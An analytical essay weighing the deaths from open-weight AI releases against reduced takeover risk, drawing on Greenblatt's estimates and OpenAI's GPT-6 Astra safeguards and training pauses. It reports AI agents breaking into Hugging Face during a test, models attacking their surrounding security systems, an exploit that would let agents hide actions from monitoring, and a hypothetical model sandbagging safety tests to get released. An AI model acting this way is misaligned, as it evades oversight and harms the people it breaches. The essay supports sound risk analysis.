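In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its training. An unnamed source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the incident had started a broader shift in how AI labs think about scaling safely. Also in July, members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. No human attacker was involved in the incident, but a human attack might provoke a similar reaction.

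*Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that in politics, people usually resent preparing for a disaster and then overreact to the first small one. AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. Someone who would have killed one person with an anthrax letter will kill two, and the government will panic and ban everything. The essay therefore concludes that there is little point in spending political capital on banning open-weight models in advance.

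The essay also gives the best objection to its own argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempted attack in the short time between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. The essay responds that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

The long-task method adds a 1 in 4,000 chance of an epidemic. If an epidemic led governments to delay AI by a year, the expected delay from this added risk would be about 2.2 hours, an eighth of the 17.5 hours. Network break-ins are more likely and could matter more. If the method added a 5% chance of an incident that stopped the whole field for two weeks, the expected delay would be nearly 17 hours. But this probably overstates the delay, since even the Hugging Face incident stopped only some training, mainly at one company.

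The reviewer shouldn't subtract these hours with any confidence. A frightened government may pass bad laws. One of Greenblatt's commenters thought COVID-19 had made societies worse at making decisions, and a wave of bioterrorism could do the same at a critical time. Also, hardly anyone would accept "the attack might frighten people into acting" as a reason to publish something that helps attackers.

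### Greenblatt's argument about open-weight models

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Greenblatt weighed the two kinds of harm in a real case. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other companies seemed likely to reach that level soon, if they hadn't already, and Greenblatt asked whether it would be bad for some of their models to be open-weight.

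Greenblatt estimated that such releases would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had this ability. At $1 million to $10 million per life, those deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To match that, the ordinary benefits of open weights would have to raise GDP by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with releasing the same models closed, and he doubted they were that large.

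Greenblatt nevertheless thought the benefits probably outweighed the harms, because open weights could lower the risk of AI systems seizing control from people. Researchers outside the AI companies can retrain an open-weight model, remove its refusals and study its internal workings. Open models also show the public what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, and expected takeover and other AI risks to kill perhaps 20% of people on average.

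### Where the 100,000 deaths come from

Greenblatt attributed most of the deaths to a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he said killed about 30 million people. He thought open-weight models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". But a 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is only 30,000 expected deaths. Reaching 100,000 would require either a 0.33% chance or an average pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19. For example, a 0.15% chance would be enough if one in ten of these pandemics killed 400 million people and the rest killed 30 million.

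He gave two reasons to expect a heavy tail: pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, and an early attack that got a lot of media attention might inspire others, as mass shootings in the United States do. Neither reason is enough to estimate the size of the tail, so the 100,000 is best read as a judgement that includes these dangers, not as the product of the two numbers he gave.

Greenblatt believed his estimate was similar to those of relevant experts. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, experts predicted that yearly risk would rise by 1.2 percentage points. That rise would produce 100,000 expected deaths a year if the average epidemic killed 8.3 million people, which is over three times Righetti's average.

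Vasco Grilo, commenting on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, compared Greenblatt's estimate with past deaths from epidemics. Epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year between 1900 and 2023, which would be 2.36 million people a year at the 2025 population. Greenblatt's estimate would increase that by about 4%. Grilo had little idea whether this was too low or too high, and the average doesn't help much in judging it, because almost all of those deaths came from natural diseases.

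### How much takeover risk would offset the deaths?

If only living people count and a takeover would kill everyone, open weights make up for a year's deaths by lowering the chance of a takeover by

$$\frac{100{,}000}{8.2\text{ billion}} = 0.000012,$$

or about 0.0012 percentage points. That is only 1/25,000 of Greenblatt's 30%. His own figures imply that a takeover would kill at most two thirds of people on average, which raises the required reduction to about 0.0018 points. If the models went on adding 100,000 deaths a year for five years, it would be about 0.009 points.

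The main strength of the argument is that these reductions are very small. Even someone who thinks outside researchers contribute little to safety may accept that they contribute this much. But an equally small increase in takeover risk would do as much harm as the reduction would do good, so the argument depends on open weights lowering the risk on balance. Greenblatt said he would not fully justify that claim in the essay because it involves difficult questions about the value of extra safety research and public awareness.

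One way open weights can raise the risk is by speeding up AI development. Greenblatt noted that researchers outside the companies could use them to advance AI in general, which he thought was probably bad. He also mentioned a more speculative possibility, that free models might slow AI development by reducing the leading companies' profits, and therefore investment in AI.

If r is 0.1 points, making the whole field 1% faster causes 82,000 expected deaths for each year the speed-up lasts. Open-weight models would therefore do as much harm through acceleration as through bioterrorism if they made the field about 1.2% faster, however long the lead is.

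### When acceleration changes the verdict

Greenblatt expected open weights to become harmful on balance once models could speed up algorithmic progress by about 1.5 times, or could copy themselves and keep running without human help. He thought biological risk would also rise sharply once models could speed up research on new bioweapons, but was less certain that this would make open weights harmful on balance.

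He didn't derive the 1.5 from a calculation. At an r of 0.1 points, a model that made its users 1.5 times as productive would do as much harm through acceleration as through bioterrorism if those users accounted for 2.4% of the field's progress. This makes 1.5 look like a rather high threshold, unless the safety benefits are large or r is lower. But the leading companies would have closed models at least as good, so an open one would mostly speed up groups behind them.

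A release can also reveal how developers made the model. Greenblatt opposed releases that leak important algorithmic advances unknown to the other main developers, though he thought most companies leaked so much that this was rarely decisive. The participants in *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* agreed that the release of Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok had barely affected timelines. As far as they knew, neither company had an interesting technique that others could learn from the weights. A paper that publishes a training recipe, by contrast, teaches readers the technique directly.

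### Why Greenblatt wouldn't campaign for release

Greenblatt thought releasing these models was probably good on balance, but he declined to advocate it. The deaths are a large and fairly direct harm, the reduction in takeover risk is uncertain, and he thought advocates could achieve more with other campaigns. He also said a company would be taking a "unilateral and aggressive action" if it released such a model without the approval of an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly.

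He didn't want people who worry about takeover to campaign against these releases either, because they would be starting a damaging fight with the many supporters of open models over something that probably reduces the risk they care about most. He still wanted them to hold companies to their safety commitments and to press for proper tests and screening of synthetic DNA orders. Developers could also remove virology from the training data. He guessed this would cut the bioterrorism risk by a factor of two or three, though a terrorist could retrain the model on the missing material.

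Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, took a different position in a July 2026 statement. It opposed a ban on open-weight models but wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. It also worried that attackers might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while defenders needed years to respond. The tests could measure how much a model helps attackers but not how much its release would help safety researchers, so they can't settle Greenblatt's question.

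### The estimate for gpt-oss-120b

In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model called gpt-oss-120b. Greenblatt guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 additional deaths, but tentatively supported it. He expected it to help his own organisation, Redwood Research, and others doing similar work, so he has direct knowledge of the benefit but also stands to gain from it.

Greenblatt's estimate of 2,000 deaths is a fiftieth of his figure of 100,000 for a year of such models, partly because other open-weight models were already available. He said it would have been higher if OpenAI were the only developer, or if the others were always at least as careful. He also saw only about a 25% chance that the model would turn out to meet OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A 25% chance of 100,000 deaths a year gives an expected 25,000 a year, or about 2,000 for a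 one-month lead over the next comparable model. Greenblatt didn't explain how he reached his estimate, so this is only one possible calculation.

A 1 in 4 million reduction in the chance that everyone dies would offset 2,000 deaths. One commenter thought the number of deaths was close to zero, because the model did much worse on unfamiliar tests than on well-known ones. Greenblatt said this was plausible. But a weak model is also less useful to safety researchers, so if the estimate of deaths is too high for this reason, the estimate of the benefit is too high as well.

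### Objections to the argument

Commenters on Greenblatt's main essay disputed both the benefits and the harms. The most damaging objection was that safety researchers hardly use the largest open models. One commenter looked for safety research using the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models and found very little. Researchers mostly used much smaller models, which become dangerous later and are cheaper to train without biology data. If so, developers could withhold the largest models and keep most of the benefit to safety research.

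Others replied that people do use models with 70 billion parameters, some of which are close to the best available, and that better tools would make large models easier to study. Someone in the discussion also admitted that further open models might hardly matter for safety, in which case almost nothing would offset the expected misuse deaths.

Another commenter doubted that many terrorists try to maximise deaths. The security writer Bruce Schneier had run a contest for ideas about how to do enormous damage with few resources, and terrorists had ignored methods much easier than making a virus. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk, but he thought a few slightly competent attempts would justify such a small probability. Another reader thought 0.1% a year was too low. The experts' 1.2 points partly support that reader, although the question they answered also covered much smaller epidemics.

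Two objections concerned the risk of takeover itself. The first was that open weights could bring more groups close to the leading edge of AI. North Korea, for example, probably couldn't train a top model from scratch but might be able to retrain one for dangerous uses. The second was that a dangerous model might deliberately do badly on its safety tests so that its developer would release it, and nobody could then shut down every copy. Since a 0.0012-point change is enough to offset a year's deaths, even a small chance of either could reverse Greenblatt's conclusion.

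### GPT-6 Astra: one release, two remedies

While preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that the model met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. It said such a model could do severe damage if a malicious user directed an attack or if the model acted without permission.

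OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber features to hinder malicious users. When it released the model on 3 September, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also trained Astra to refuse more often. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

These restrictions could not prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened before any customer was involved. OpenAI responded to that danger by slowing its own training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring,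 and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when they were supposed to be solving a different task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

Neither remedy could replace the other, since a pause in training doesn't limit what customers later do with the finished model. Both also had drawbacks. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including network defense, and the pause delayed research.

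The second danger OpenAI named is a model that acts without permission, which is a different danger from acceleration. OpenAI said it paused because it needed better monitoring, alignment and security, and it never put a value on the lost time. The pause must still have slowed AI a little. If OpenAI accounted for a fifth of the field's progress and the pause stopped a third of its work, the two-week pause would have delayed the field by about 22 hours, slightly more than publishing the long-task method would speed it up. Those fractions are guesses, and OpenAI may have made up some of the time later.

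OpenAI paused training again in September after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood had also found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

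GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, combined the two hazards more clearly. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's assessment that the model met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released outside the company that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the same month, OpenAI acknowledged that its new safety requirements slow its releases. If open-weight models continue to follow closed ones by four to eight months, Greenblatt's question about models that speed up AI research may soon apply to a real release.

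### The long-task method: is the recipe worth publishing?

The reviewer of the long-task method can also use different remedies for the two hazards. Suppose a summary with the measurements but no training recipe would add 70 misuse deaths instead of 350 and shift timelines by 0.001 years instead of 0.002. Leaving out the recipe would prevent four fifths of the misuse deaths, because few attackers could rebuild the method without it. It would prevent only half of the timeline shift, because a good AI laboratory could work out much of the method from the summary.

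She can compare this with her other options, such as sending the recipe privately to ten safety researchers. If each has a 95% chance of keeping it secret, there is about a 40% chance of a leak. In the table, a leak counts as immediate publication, which overstates the harm if the leak comes later. The table also uses an r of 0.1 points and leaves out any benefit of transformative AI arriving earlier.

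| Option | Misuse deaths | Timeline shift | Total harm, in deaths | Cut in existential risk needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything now | 350 | 0.002 years | 16,750 | 2.0 in a million |
| Wait three months, then publish | 175 | 0.001 years | 8,375 | 1.0 in a million |
| Publish the summary | 70 | 0.001 years | 8,270 | 1.0 in a million |
| Share the recipe with ten people | 140 | 0.0008 years | 6,700 | 0.8 in a million |
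| Withhold everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Publishing the full recipe would cause an expected 280 more misuse deaths than publishing the summary. It would also shorten AI timelines by 0.001 more years, which counts as much as 8,200 deaths. The total is equivalent to 8,480 deaths, or about 1.03 per million of the world's 8.2 billion people. The recipe is therefore worth publishing only if it cuts existential risk by about one in a million more than the summary does.

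At this r, one in a million is worth about nine hours of everyone's preparation. Safety researchers would have the recipe for six months before another group published it, so the recipe would have to speed up all preparation by about 0.2% during that time. If 1,000 people were doing the work, that would mean saving about one person-year in total.

The recipe also makes the AI field 0.2% faster than the summary would, so it has to speed up preparation by slightly more than it speeds up AI development. This holds for a wide range of r. The required speed-up in preparation is 0.20% when r is 1 point and 0.27% when r is 0.01 points, because the misuse deaths then matter more. The reviewer can judge the recipe against the summary without knowing r if she gives no credit for AI arriving earlier.

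Publishing the summary must also be better than withholding everything, which requires it to cut existential risk by about one in a million. It easily meets that threshold if Christiano was right that publishing such measurements does 5 to 10 times more good than harm.

The objection about DeepSeek's models suggests she should find out whether safety researchers would train an agent with the recipe. They may say they want it but never use it, in which case it saves them no work. She can ask the main safety groups what they would do with the recipe that they couldn't do with the measurements, and how much work it would save. If only one or two groups have a good answer, she can publish the summary and send them the recipe.
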